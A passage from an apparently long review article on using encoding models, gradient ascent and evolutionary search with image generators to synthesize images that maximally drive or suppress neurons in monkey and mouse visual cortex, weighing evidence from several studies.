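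In these 55 neurons, the MEIs evoked reliably stronger responses than the natural crops. The test appears to compare each neuron's response to its MEI with its average response to the crops, so the best crop may have driven some neurons as strongly as the MEI did. Still, the result shows that a single V4 neuron can prefer a complicated pattern, such as a grid, a fur-like texture or an eye-like shape, so the complexity of the images from Bashivan's experiment did not have to come from pooling.

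Willeke et al. found no loss of accuracy on the new closed-loop images. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses averaged 0.61 for both these images and ordinary photographs. Bashivan's group did find a gap, but the two results measure different things. Each closed-loop session used one MEI and seven natural crops for each of six neurons. If all of them entered the comparison, only 6 of the 48 images were synthetic. A model could also score well on this set just by predicting that a neuron would respond more strongly to the eight images chosen for it than to the 40 chosen for other neurons. The spread of scores across neurons was almost twice as large as for photographs, so predictions got worse for some neurons and better for others.

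Some of the improvement could still be real. Willeke's team fitted their models to thousands of photographs, while the 2018 team fitted theirs to 320 images. Willeke's team also used a robust network, the kind that reduced the gap in Ren and Bashivan's comparison. To separate these explanations, someone would need to calculate the correlation over synthetic images alone, with many per neuron.

### Does an MEI reflect the neuron or the network?

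Willeke et al. then synthesized MEIs for the 889 neurons in the larger data set whose responses their model predicted well enough, and sorted the images by similarity. The images formed 17 groups, several of which resembled patterns that drive units inside InceptionV1, another network trained to classify photographs. The researchers suggested that brains and artificial networks might share encoding strategies.

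Both the paper's reviewers objected that this reasoning may be circular. Every MEI came from a model built on ResNet-50, a network trained for the same kind of task as InceptionV1, so some resemblance was likely from the start. One reviewer asked whether ResNet was "just re-stating what it already knows", and both wanted the analysis repeated with other kinds of network. The objection also applies to LEIs. Karantzas and colleagues found that the LEIs of many V4 neurons are coherent patterns too, but those images also come from a ResNet-50.

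In the readout r = w·φ(x) + b, the recordings determine w, but the network alone determines the features φ. Gradient ascent can only build an image from patterns that affect φ. If a neuron responds to something that no combination of these features captures, its MEI will not show it. The researchers' choices of blur and contrast limit also influence the image.

Testing the images in the animal partly answers the objection that MEIs merely reflect the biases of ResNet-50. If they did, an MEI would not be expected to excite one particular cell. The most useful comparison is with the MEIs for other neurons in the same session, which the same network produced under the same constraints. The cell responded less to these than to its own MEI. They also had much the same effect as natural crops chosen for other neurons, so looking synthetic gave an image little advantage. The information that made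 an MEI work must therefore have come from the recordings.

A strong response to an image doesn't show which parts of the image caused it. An MEI might contain a curve that drives the neuron, surrounded by texture that ResNet-50 tends to produce but that has no effect on the neuron. Cowley and colleagues tested this with photographs that strongly drove a V4 neuron, blurring the patches that their model identified as important. Responses fell by 46% on average, compared with 4% when the same number of pixels were blurred in random places. The same test on MEIs would show how much of each image is needed to drive the neuron.

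The animal test also doesn't show that the image is the only good one. A different network might produce an image that looks quite different and drives the neuron at least as strongly. This is a realistic possibility because Ren and Bashivan found that equally accurate models make different predictions for individual images. Researchers could settle the question by synthesizing MEIs for one neuron from several unrelated networks and comparing the responses.

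Walker and colleagues offer some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. They trained their whole network on the responses of mouse neurons and never on labeled photographs, so it could not have inherited features from a classifier. Its MEIs were still complex and excited the neurons more than natural crops did. However, the network did have convolutional layers, and results from mouse V1 may not carry over to monkey V4.

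The claim about 17 groups has weaker support than the claim about individual images, because it relies on model-generated images for 889 neurons, and the researchers had tested MEIs in the animal for only 55. The same caution applies to their finding that neurons along one probe have similar MEIs. In a test, 25 lab members who knew what an MEI was picked out the set of images from a single probe insertion 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reviewer pointed out that contacts on the same probe share electrical hardware, which could make their signals look more alike than the neurons are.

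### Choosing images on which models disagree

Willeke's team completed the loop once per session. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues repeated it many times, alternating between recording from V4 and retraining their model. According to the 2023 preprint, the model passed the output of a middle layer of ResNet-50 to an ensemble of 25 smaller networks and averaged their predictions. They trained the ensemble on data from 44 recording sessions in three monkeys, with about 78,000 different images.

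Before some sessions, the researchers ran 500,000 photographs through the ensemble and selected those with the highest variance in predicted response across the 25 networks. All 25 had been trained on the same recordings, so when their predictions for an image differ, the existing data are not enough to determine how the neurons will respond to it. Recording the neurons' response to such an image is therefore more informative than confirming a prediction that all the networks share. The monkey saw the selected images in the next session, and the researchers used the responses in the next round of training.

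The team also used "gaudy" images, which they made from photographs by setting each red, green and blue value to its maximum if it was above the average for that color and to zero if it was below. The resulting images have at most eight colors and very strong edges.

To measure the benefit, Cowley and colleagues trained one set of models on these special images and another on the same number of randomly chosen photographs, then tested both on ordinary photographs. The models trained on the special images made better predictions, even though those images looked less like the test images. The comparison combines both kinds of special images, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive choice.

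Other changes helped too, including a nonlinear readout and data from more sessions. The full ensemble explained a median of 60% of the explainable variance, compared with 45% for a linear readout from ResNet-50. It also predicted the V4 responses from Bashivan's study, without having been trained on them, about as well as it predicted those from the lab that built it.

### Compressing the model

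The ensemble had 60 million parameters, far too many for anyone to trace how it turns an image into a firing rate. Cowley and colleagues therefore built a small model for each neuron in two stages. In the first, called distillation, they ran 12 million photographs through the ensemble and trained a five-layer network to reproduce its predictions. This gave the small network far more examples than any recording could. A network of this size trained directly on the recordings explained only 11% of the explainable variance.

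In the second stage, pruning, the researchers removed filters whose output hardly varied across images, then retrained what was left. A typical compact model had 164 filters and explained 55% of the explainable variance, only slightly less than the ensemble. It had roughly 12,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer than the ensemble. The 2026 article also reports strong compression for V1 and IT.

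Researchers can work out why a model this small responds strongly to a particular image. One compact model responded most to images containing several small dots, and the researchers traced this preference to six filters in its third layer. Four of them respond to the curved corners of a dot. When the dot is small, their outputs overlap and add up. When it is large, the corners are too far apart for this, and the other two filters, which detect long edges, suppress the response. A tiny dot produces too little activity for a strong response. The researchers also found real V4 neurons that preferred dots. It isn't known whether a similar circuit produces their preference, but physiologists can test this more easily than an explanation that involves a network with 60 million parameters.

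### Synthesized images against 500,000 photographs

Cowley and colleagues tested three kinds of image on V4 neurons in two monkeys. For each compact model, they picked the photograph out of 500,000 with the highest predicted response, synthesized an image from noise by gradient ascent, and slightly altered existing photographs to raise or lower the predicted response.

The selected photographs drove the neurons 137% above their average response to random photographs, and the synthesized images drove them 153% above it. In a direct comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. The models had predicted that the synthesized images would produce stronger responses, by an average of 112 spikes per second. Their predictions for the synthesized images were less accurate than using the average response as the prediction for every neuron, while their predictions for the selected photographs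 were modestly more accurate than that.

This result is compatible with the earlier ones, though it seems to count against the claim that synthesized images drive V4 beyond its natural range. Bashivan's team compared its synthesized images with 640 images, and Willeke's team used the best crops from 5,000. If responses were normally distributed, going from 5,000 photographs to 500,000 would raise the expected best response by about one standard deviation. Willeke's team also gave the natural crops the same contrast as the MEIs, while Cowley's photographs kept their original contrast.

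In Cowley's test, the researchers could not be sure of recording the same neurons from one session to the next, so they paired each newly recorded neuron with whichever existing compact model best predicted its responses to other images. Some of the synthesized images may therefore have been tested on neurons that only resembled the intended target. An image tailored in detail to one neuron could lose more from such a mismatch than an ordinary photograph would. Even so, the result shows the risk of relying on predicted responses, because a study that compared the two kinds of image only in the model would have reported a huge advantage that the neurons didn't show.

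The models did much better with small changes to natural images. The researchers stopped the search once the average pixel value had shifted by about 4% of its full range, a difference they intended to be visible. Changes designed to raise the response increased it by 84% on average compared with the original photographs, and changes designed to lower it reduced it by 33%.

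## Images evolved from a neuron's own responses

The encoding models used to make Bashivan's and Cowley's synthetic images predicted responses to those images less accurately than responses to photographs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by scoring each image by the neuron's firing rate instead of using a model. An image generator turns a set of latent codes into pictures. A monkey views them while an electrode records the neuron's firing rate, and an evolutionary algorithm uses these rates to produce the next set of codes.

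### Early searches

This kind of search is much older than modern image generators. ALOPEX, short for "algorithm of pattern extraction", dates from 1974. It changes every part of a picture at random and correlates these changes with the change in firing. In a simple form, the next change to pixel i is

k · Δxᵢ · Δr + noise

where Δxᵢ is the last change to that pixel, Δr is the change in firing rate that followed and k is a positive constant. If a pixel got brighter and the rate rose, the pixel tends to get brighter again. All the pixels change at once, so the experimenter doesn't have to test them one by one. Tzanakou, Michalak and Harth (1979), in *The alopex process*, applied the method to single neurons in the frog's visual tectum, a midbrain area that receives signals from the eye.

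ALOPEX adjusts a single picture to increase a neuron's firing, so it can get stuck on a local peak. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, describe genetic algorithms as a way to reduce this risk. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of stimuli. Those that produce more firing are more likely to become parents, and the algorithm creates new stimuli by mixing the parents' parameters and randomly changing some of them. Ian Winter's group used this method on auditory neurons, with sounds that varied in four parameters, and the results matched those from conventional tests. Charles Connor's group then evolved two-dimensional shapes for V4 neurons and three-dimensional shapes for IT neurons. Repeated runs gave consistent results, and the researchers could use the responses to fit models that predicted the neurons' responses to other shapes.

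Such a search can only find images that its parameters can describe. A program that draws smooth solid shapes cannot produce fur or a realistic face, even if a neuron would respond strongly to them.

### Breeding image codes

Ponce and colleagues replaced these hand-designed shapes with an image generator and called the method XDREAM. Other researchers had trained the generator, a neural network, on more than a million photographs to reconstruct each one from the activity of 4,096 units in a late layer of AlexNet. It turns any list of 4,096 numbers into a color image of 256 by 256 pixels. It can also produce images unlike its training photographs, because the list doesn't have to come from a photograph. In one test, it approximated a Monet painting and a picture of Neptune.

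A run starts with 40 codes that produce blurry gray textures. Each image appears once, for 100 milliseconds, and covers the site's receptive field. Its score is the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appears, minus the baseline rate in the first 60 milliseconds.

The ten codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm creates the other 30 by combining pairs of parents. To choose parents, it converts each score to z, the number of standard deviations above the generation's mean, and picks code i with probability

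pᵢ = exp(0.5 zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(0.5 zⱼ)

A code two standard deviations above the mean is therefore 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. The two parents contribute to the new code in a ratio of 75 to 25. Each number in the new code then has a one-in-four chance of changing by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75.

This mild preference for high scores is useful because each score comes from a single showing. For a neuron firing at 100 spikes per second, the random error is about 28 spikes per second, as large as the entire improvement in some runs. The ten surviving codes also get a new score in the next generation, so a code that ranked high by luck is likely to drop out.

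Runs lasted up to 250 generations. Each generation also included 40 showings of reference images, so a full run had 20,000 showings. At 200 to 300 milliseconds each, these would take 67 to 100 minutes without breaks. Actual sessions lasted one to three hours.

### Evolved images against photographs

Ponce and colleagues carried out 46 runs on IT sites in six monkeys, and the average response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the runs. Each monkey's average increase was between 25 and 84 spikes per second. Responses to the reference images stayed stable or fell slightly, so a general rise in the site's activity cannot explain the result.

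Exceeding the best reference image was harder. The highest response to a synthetic image was significantly greater than the highest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 runs, and significantly lower in one. The other 21 runs showed no significant difference, but the comparison used single showings and could easily have missed a modest one. The reference set also contained 108 images in some runs and 2,550 in others.

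The photographs of the animal-care worker in a mask and gown came from one of the few runs in which natural images did better than evolved ones, by 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. The search at this site started from random textures, yet it ended with images that somewhat resembled the worker, so it had found roughly the same feature.

For another neuron, in PIT, three runs on different days all ended with a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown round area with dark spots. Two days after one of these runs, the researchers showed the neuron 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each generation, 10 to 12 times each. Images from later generations still produced higher firing rates than those from earlier ones, so the improvement was not just due to chance high responses on single trials. Five of the ten most effective natural images showed a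 monkey's head and torso.

The team also tested whether evolved images could predict a site's responses to new photographs. They used AlexNet features to choose photographs with high, intermediate and low similarity to each evolved image. The most similar photographs produced stronger responses than the other photographs, and the least similar produced the weakest. The evolved images produced stronger responses than any group of photographs.

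Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, extended the method to more than 250 runs in two monkeys. They kept the generator but changed the search algorithm to covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which draws new codes from a normal distribution. After each generation, CMA-ES moves the center of the distribution toward the codes that scored well and stretches it along directions that led to improvement.

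Rose and colleagues chose reference images that already drove each site strongly. At the border of V1 and V2, the final synthetic images produced significantly stronger responses than the reference images in 97% of runs in one monkey and 89% in the other. The figures were 79% and 67% in V4, and 61% and 55% in IT. The test compared the two groups of images, so a single reference image could still have outperformed every synthetic image. The searches also took longer in later areas. Responses rose halfway to their maximum after 10 to 12 generations in V1/V2 and after 16 to 18 in IT.

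### Checks where the answer is known

In V1, researchers can measure a neuron's preferred orientation separately, using striped patterns. Ponce and colleagues did this at four sites in a seventh monkey and compared the preferred orientations with those in the part of the evolved image that fell inside the receptive field. The two had an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

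Artificial units allow a stricter check of the method, because the best possible pattern for a unit in the first layer of an AlexNet variant can be calculated directly from its weights. The evolved images resembled these patterns. In all four layers that Ponce and colleagues tested, evolved images often activated units more strongly than any of the 1.4 million photographs.

*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) repeated these tests on other networks and added noise like that of real neurons. In a simulation where a good image produced about 20 spikes, the method still found images that drove units in some layers more strongly than every photograph did. But for the network's final layer, it did no better than showing random photographs. Those units respond very selectively, as some IT neurons do, so a better image may exist even when a search in IT fails to find one.

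Without the noise, two methods that estimate gradients from small changes outperformed the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers. With noise, the genetic algorithm matched or outperformed both in every layer, and the simpler of the two often failed to find good images. Changing the starting codes usually altered the final activation by less than 10%, although the resulting images differed in detail.

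### Two generators, three areas

All these experiments with real neurons used the same generator, so it was unclear how much of the images' appearance came from the neurons. Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce addressed this in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* by adding a second generator. The original, DeePSim, tends to produce textures without a clear object. The new one, BigGAN, produces realistic pictures of objects from codes of 256 numbers, half of which control the kind of object and half features such as its pose and size.

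BigGAN's pictures look more like photographs, but DeePSim can produce a wider range of images. In reconstructions of 101 randomly chosen photographs, DeePSim's pixels had a median correlation of 0.89 with the originals, compared with 0.60 for BigGAN's. BigGAN often matched the overall color but put a single figure in the middle, whatever the photograph showed.

In each session, the researchers picked one site and ran two CMA-ES searches for it at the same time, one per generator. They analyzed 154 sessions in two monkeys and counted a search as successful if firing in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two:

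| Area | DeePSim (texture-like) | BigGAN (object-like) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 (97%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| PIT | 67 of 106 (63%) | 65 of 106 (61%) |

A search counted as a success if it improved on its own starting point, even if the final images did not outperform photographs. These rates therefore can't be compared with the 2019 study, where evolved images clearly outperformed photographs in 24 of 46 cases. Choosing the best pair of generations afterwards also makes a rise easier to find by chance, but the pattern across areas was the same when the researchers used the last two generations instead.

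BigGAN had another disadvantage under this measure because its first images produced stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. The responses at the end of the search are therefore a fairer comparison. In V1 and V4, DeePSim's final images produced significantly stronger responses than BigGAN's. In the 61 PIT sessions where both searches succeeded, the final responses were practically identical, at 82% of the session's highest generation average for both generators. BigGAN's searches in PIT took about 18 generations to reach 80% of their maximum improvement, compared with 22 for DeePSim.

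DeePSim's and BigGAN's images produced equal average firing in PIT, but the timing differed. DeePSim's images produced more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds on. The researchers had scored images by the average rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds, which covers both periods. If they had stopped counting spikes at 90 milliseconds, DeePSim's texture-like images would probably have scored higher in PIT as well, so the best image for a neuron depends partly on the time window used.

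### Must a super-stimulus look unnatural?

Researchers sometimes use the term "super-stimulus" for an image that outperforms every natural image in a set. Ponce and colleagues noted that their evolved images looked unrealistic, and suggested that these might lie on tuning axes that extend beyond anything a monkey would normally see. The results with BigGAN weaken this argument for PIT, where realistic objects could raise firing as much as abstract textures. The earlier images looked strange at least partly because DeePSim produces such images even without a neuron to guide it. Some of its images contained the same odd patch to the right of center, which Ponce and colleagues traced to a flaw in the generator. But the PIT result shows only that the two kinds of synthetic image were equally effective, not that either was more effective than the best photographs.

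The two images for a site usually looked different overall but seemed to share a small feature. At one PIT site, DeePSim's search ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN's with a bird on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curve to the surface. At another site, both images had an orange-red patch in the same place. This suggests that many PIT neurons respond to a local feature that can appear in a texture or in an object.

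The statistical evidence for this is reliable but modest. The researchers mapped which parts of the images best predicted each site's firing, then compared the maps from the two searches. The median correlation was 0.13 for maps from the same site and close to zero for maps from different sites. A measure of overall similarity was 0.41 for images from the same site and 0.40 for images from different sites. These differences are small enough that some neurons may respond to several unrelated features.

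A search can only find images that its generator can produce. DeePSim can easily produce the kind of isolated edge that many V1 neurons prefer, while BigGAN has to fit it into a picture of an object. All ten BigGAN searches in V1 failed, though two succeeded under a looser statistical threshold. This result therefore depends on the generator as much as on the neurons. The highest response in any search is also only a lower limit on what the neuron could produce, because a third generator might find an image that drives it more strongly.

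Unlike PIT neurons, artificial units responded more strongly to DeePSim's images than to BigGAN's in every network and layer the researchers tested. The gap was smaller in the final layers, whose units classify objects. The researchers suggest that timing may explain the difference between units and neurons, because most vision networks give a single fixed response to an image instead of one that develops over time.

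The mismatch has other possible explanations. DeePSim learned to reconstruct images from the features of a convolutional network, which may make it especially good at driving units in similar networks. A real neuron also has a maximum firing rate, so two effective images could produce equal responses because both bring it close to that limit. Whatever the reason, in model-based synthesis, an encoding model built on one of these networks could wrongly predict stronger responses to texture-like images for a PIT neuron that responds equally well to objects.

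### Tuning around a peak

Once a search has found an effective image, researchers can vary it gradually to see how quickly the neuron's response falls. Wang and Ponce did this in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (2022), using the generator that produces texture-like images. They proposed that an ordinary tuning curve, such as firing rate against edge orientation, is a slice through a landscape with many dimensions. Around the evolved images, the slices were smooth and bell-shaped.

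In the 2026 study, the researchers did the same with BigGAN in four monkeys. They measured

r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

where z* is the average code at the end of the search, v is a direction in code space, α is the distance moved in that direction, G is the generator and f is the neuron's firing rate. They tested 10 to 20 directions per site, at right angles to one another, and adjusted the steps so that each changed the image by a similar amount to a viewer.

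After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the curves with a significant effect were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps, which only rose or only fell. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. A neuron can therefore seem to respond more and more strongly as a feature increases simply because the experimenter tested only one side of a peak. This could reconcile the bell-shaped curves with earlier reports of ramps in face-selective neurons.

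These peaks may exist only among the images a generator can produce. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem about layered networks in which no layer has more units than the one before it, each unit's output rises with its input, and the connections meet a technical condition. A unit's response in such a network cannot have an isolated peak in the space of pixel values, so the best stimulus always lies at the edge of what the screen or the contrast limit allows. But a straight line in code space traces a curved path through pixel space, and the response can peak partway along that path. A bell-shaped curve therefore doesn't show that the evolved image is better than all similar images, including those the generator cannot produce.

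Ponce and colleagues also ranked images by how strongly each site responded to them. When they moved, resized or rotated the images, the ranking changed less for natural images than for evolved ones. An evolved image may therefore lose some of its advantage when it appears at a different size or position.

### Evolution compared with model-based synthesis

Ponce and colleagues compared the two approaches at two sites in one monkey. They fitted models based on AlexNet to each site's responses to natural images, then used gradient ascent to synthesize images, either by changing pixels or by changing the generator's codes. In a later session, they showed the monkey these images, evolved images and photographs, each 25 to 36 times. The evolved images produced significantly stronger responses than either kind of model-based image. The models had overestimated the responses to their own images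 and underestimated the responses to the evolved ones.

The evolved images also outperformed model-based images from the same generator, so the generator cannot explain this result, and the errors must have come largely from the models. But the test covered only two sites and used a standard AlexNet. A robust network, or a model fitted to more varied images, might have narrowed the gap.

Evolution also avoids the need to find the same neuron again, because the search and the test happen in one continuous session. It resembles a black-box attack in machine learning, which uses only a system's outputs and no knowledge of how the system works.

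The main drawback is that each run serves only one goal. Gaziv and colleagues used the same 10,000 or so photographs for fitting at all their sites, while an evolution run can use just as many synthetic images to find effective ones for a single site. At one run a day, covering a 96-electrode array would take more than three months.

A run can also target several sites at once. Ponce and colleagues used the average firing rate across an array of up to 32 sites as the score, and firing rose significantly at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of individual sites in three monkeys. Xiao and Kreiman point out that the score could be anything an experimenter can compute quickly enough, including how closely the firing of many neurons matches a chosen pattern. But each new pattern would need its own run, and a score based on many sites includes the noise from all of them. With a fitted model, the experimenter can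 change the goal and compute new images without recording again.

Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two approaches. Each run produces thousands of images with recorded responses, many of them near the neuron's peak, where models fitted to photographs tend to be inaccurate. The 2026 study partly did this by fitting a model to the data from each search and using gradient ascent to make the site's preferred features clearer. For most sites, the model-generated images from the two searches resembled each other more than the evolved images did.

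## Images designed to silence neurons

Researchers can use an encoding model to find the image that should excite a neuron the least, just as easily as the one that should excite it the most. But the least exciting image is harder to test, because a firing rate cannot fall below zero.

### The floor on firing rates

A neuron that fires at 3 spikes per second when the screen is gray produces an average of 0.3 spikes in a 100-millisecond window. About three quarters of such windows contain no spikes, so even an image that silences the neuron barely changes the spike count. The firing rate of a neuron with a baseline of 40 spikes per second can fall much further.

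The floor of zero spikes also limits comparisons with photographs. In the earlier example, a cell's responses to photographs are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 20. The weakest response should be about 5 spikes per second in a set of 50 photographs, but the same calculation gives −10 for a set of 640. In reality, some of the 640 photographs would silence the cell, and no optimized image could reduce its firing further.

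"Silencing" can refer to three goals. One is to make a neuron fire below its baseline. Many ordinary photographs do this, so it doesn't take the neuron outside its natural response range. A stricter goal is to make the neuron fire less than it does for the least effective natural image, which is impossible if a photograph already stops it from firing. The third is to keep a site's activity from rising above baseline while driving its neighbor, as in Bashivan and colleagues' one-hot experiments.

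An image can also lower firing without meeting any of these goals. Cowley and colleagues' alterations to photographs reduced V4 responses by 33% on average. After a drop of that size, such as from 90 to 60 spikes per second, a neuron may still be firing far above baseline.

### Neurons with room to drop

Karantzas and colleagues looked for the images that would produce the strongest and weakest responses in single macaque neurons. They kept only neurons whose responses were predicted accurately enough, with a threshold of 0.4 for the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. This left 443 of 453 neurons in V1 and 205 of 394 in V4.

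One reviewer of Karantzas and colleagues' paper thought that excluding about half the V4 neurons for low prediction accuracy might cast doubt on the V4 results. The researchers replied that V4 neurons have more complex preferences, and that the models lacked relevant information, such as which images came just before. Prediction accuracy was only weakly related to how selective a neuron was, so the threshold probably didn't favor one type of cell. But the V4 results describe only the more predictable half of the sample.

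The team called neurons with a predicted skewness of 2 or more "sparse" because they respond strongly to only a few images. The rest, 71% of neurons in V1 and 82% in V4, were non-sparse. The cutoff is a convenience, since skewness varies continuously across neurons.

Non-sparse neurons tended to have high baselines, and many photographs lowered their firing. The skewness of the predicted responses correlated moderately with that of the recorded test responses (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4).

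### Synthesizing and screening for the least exciting images

Karantzas and colleagues synthesized each LEI by starting from noise and taking 256 steps. At each step, they averaged the gradients from four slightly shifted copies of the image, which favors patterns that work without exact alignment. Keeping the l2 norm fixed matters especially for LEIs, because otherwise the search could settle on a blank gray patch.

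The V4 model also has a floor built in. It first calculates a weighted sum of image features, s, and then converts it to a predicted response:

r = s + 1 if s ≥ 0, and r = eˢ if s < 0

The prediction therefore approaches zero but never becomes negative. Lowering s from −5 to −10 changes r by less than 0.01. The search can keep changing the image at this point, but this barely affects the predicted response.

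The researchers also screened 1,281,167 photographs to find those with the lowest predicted responses. Screening can only find images already in the collection, but it avoids the artificial patterns that gradient methods can create.

### A second feature that suppresses firing

For most non-sparse neurons, the least activating images shared a recognizable feature. They should have had little in common if only the preferred feature affected a neuron's activity. In V4, the shared feature could be a particular contour, texture or combination of colors. In V1, the suppressing images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, coarseness, texture or the position of the light and dark stripes.

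The researchers simulated a simple cell and a complex cell to see whether standard models of V1 could explain this. The simple cell's least activating images had stripes at its preferred orientation, but shifted, while the complex cell's least activating images had no common pattern. Neither simulated cell matched the variety of suppressing features in the models of real neurons.

The team used DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of similarity, to measure how alike the images were. A neuron's ten least activating images were significantly more alike than random images for 281 of 315 non-sparse V1 neurons and all 168 non-sparse V4 neurons. The least activating images were about as similar to one another as the ten most activating images were.

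Karantzas and colleagues call this pattern dual-feature selectivity: one feature raises a neuron's firing above baseline and another lowers it. To test how well the two features explain responses to other images, they scored about 200,000 rendered scenes on their similarity to each V4 neuron's most and least activating images. A linear combination of the two scores explained an average of 23% of the variance in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. When they replaced both sets of reference images with random ones, the figure for non-sparse neurons fell to 4%.

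The feature that suppresses a neuron doesn't seem to be the opposite of its preferred feature in any consistent way. The models predict that an image that suppresses one neuron often excites others, so there is no general-purpose "off" image for an area.

Physiologists have long known that stripes at right angles to a V1 neuron's preferred orientation can reduce its response, and a reviewer pointed to work from 2004 on tuned suppression by natural images. The new study extends research on feature-specific suppression to a far larger range of images.

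### Could contrast explain the suppression?

Karantzas and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that equalizing the l2 norm ensured that differences in response reflected features "rather than contrast variations". After a reviewer objected that this reasoning works best for linear neurons, they replaced the claim with their caveat about remaining effects of contrast.

Two patterns with the same norm can differ in how strongly they drive the surrounding cells. Many cortical neurons receive broad inhibition that grows with the activity around them, so a pattern that excites many neighbors could suppress a cell even if the cell has no specific suppressing feature. Low effective contrast would explain a weak response, but not one below baseline.

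Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, provide some evidence against explaining suppression by contrast alone. They compared 34 visual properties, including contrast, between the photographs that most excited and most suppressed 219 model V4 neurons. The differences were large for individual neurons, but averaged across the population they were small for every property. High contrast was about as likely to go with suppression as with excitation.

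### Which images the animals saw

Karantzas and colleagues showed the monkeys photographs and, in some V4 sessions, computer-rendered scenes. They don't describe any experiment in which an animal saw an LEI.

| Suppressive images | Tested in animals? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey V1 and V4: test image with the lowest predicted response | Yes | Recorded spikes |
| Monkey V1 and V4: least activating of 1.2 million photographs | No | Model predictions |
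| Monkey V1 and V4: LEIs | No | Model predictions |
| Mouse visual cortex: least activating of 200,000 images | No | Model predictions |

For the test on recorded spikes, the researchers used the held-out images, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, each of which the monkeys had seen 20 to 50 times. For each neuron, the researchers picked the image with the lowest predicted response and checked where its recorded response ranked among the held-out images. In non-sparse neurons, these images generally produced firing below baseline. In sparse neurons, their ranks were spread almost evenly from lowest to highest, as would be expected from random selection.

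This is good evidence that ordinary images can suppress non-sparse neurons, and that the models can identify some of these images. But the baseline came from the gray screen before each run of 15 back-to-back images. If firing dropped overall during a run, some responses would fall below baseline regardless of the image. The test also provides little evidence about the most extreme images in a collection of a million, or about synthetic ones.

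For those, the team relied on its second model, which also rated the LEIs among the least effective images. In V4, this model had a completely different architecture, so the models' agreement cannot be due to a shared ResNet-50, though it could still be due to the shared recordings.

The mouse results come from 1,074 neurons in V1 and two neighboring areas, and 999 of these neurons passed the accuracy threshold. The models again found coherent suppressing images for non-sparse neurons. The team didn't report LEIs for mice, or any check of the images with the lowest predicted responses against recorded spikes. However, the skewness of the predicted responses closely matched that of the recorded ones, with correlations of at least 0.80 in all three areas.

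In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues used the monkey models to test whether words could describe the suppressing features. A language model summarized captions of each neuron's 15 least activating photographs, and an image generator drew new pictures from the summary. The researchers then rotated, resized and moved each picture to minimize the predicted response. For 97.6% of non-sparse V4 neurons, the lowest predicted response was below the 5th percentile of responses to photographs, compared with 13.3% when they adjusted random photographs in the same way. In V1, the gap was smaller (56.6% versus 23.5%), perhaps because fine differences in stripes are hard to put into words. The new pictures had little in common with the original photographs except what the summary described, so the models' predictions don't depend on accidental details of those photographs.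 These pictures, too, were tested only on the models and not on animals.

### Suppressive photographs and synthetic images in V4

Gondur and colleagues tested suppressive images in monkeys. They used Cowley and colleagues' compact models to search 500,000 photographs for the ten or twelve with the lowest predicted response for each V4 neuron. In the next session, they showed the monkeys these photographs along with about 750 random ones.

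For the median neuron, the typical suppressive photograph ranked at the 5.5th percentile of responses to random photographs. It produced little firing, but about 40 of the 750 random photographs produced less. The typical preferred photograph ranked closer to its extreme, at the 98.5th percentile, with only about 11 random photographs above it. Noise can push responses to some random photographs to either extreme, so these counts probably understate how well the images selected by the models worked.

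The suppressive photographs also produced less firing than the blank gray screen that followed them, so they met the goal of pushing firing below baseline. This baseline isn't perfect, because some neurons fire briefly when an image disappears, which would inflate the baseline.

Gondur and colleagues also compared synthetic images with the selected photographs in 130 monkey neurons. The two kinds drove neurons about equally well, but the synthetic images were significantly worse at suppressing them. This is the most direct test of images synthesized to silence V4 neurons, and it provides no evidence that such images reduce firing below the natural range.

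The recordings came from Utah arrays, so some sites probably pooled several cells. Pooling makes silencing harder, because a site falls silent only if every cell does. It can also make responses look less sparse. The researchers tested this by summing the responses of highly skewed artificial units. They had to combine about 400 units to bring the skewness down to 0.87, the median for their V4 sites, but an electrode probably picks up only two or three neurons. So pooling alone is unlikely to explain why V4 sites respond in both directions.

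### Why the evidence is thinner than for driving

In many experiments, researchers have synthesized images to excite a neuron and then shown them to the same animal. For example, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) synthesized sets of varied exciting images for 500 mouse V1 neurons. When the mice saw them, the images produced an average of 75% of the response to each neuron's MEI, close to the 85% the model had predicted. Karantzas and colleagues have not reported a comparable test for LEIs.

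Recordings also contain less information about strong suppression. An image that barely silences a neuron and one that inhibits it far more strongly both produce zero spikes. A model fitted to spike counts cannot learn the difference, so it is little help in finding the stronger image. This could be one reason Gondur and colleagues' synthetic images worked less well for suppression, although they did not test this explanation.

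Small changes in firing rate near zero also take more repeats to detect. Suppose the best photograph drives a neuron at 100 spikes per second and a synthetic image drives it at 150. With Poisson noise and a 100-millisecond window, about eight showings of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the least effective photograph produces 5 spikes per second and an LEI lowers this to 2, the same chance of detection would require about 60 showings of each. Gondur and colleagues typically showed each image a little more than five times.

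## Small changes to photographs that strongly move IT neurons

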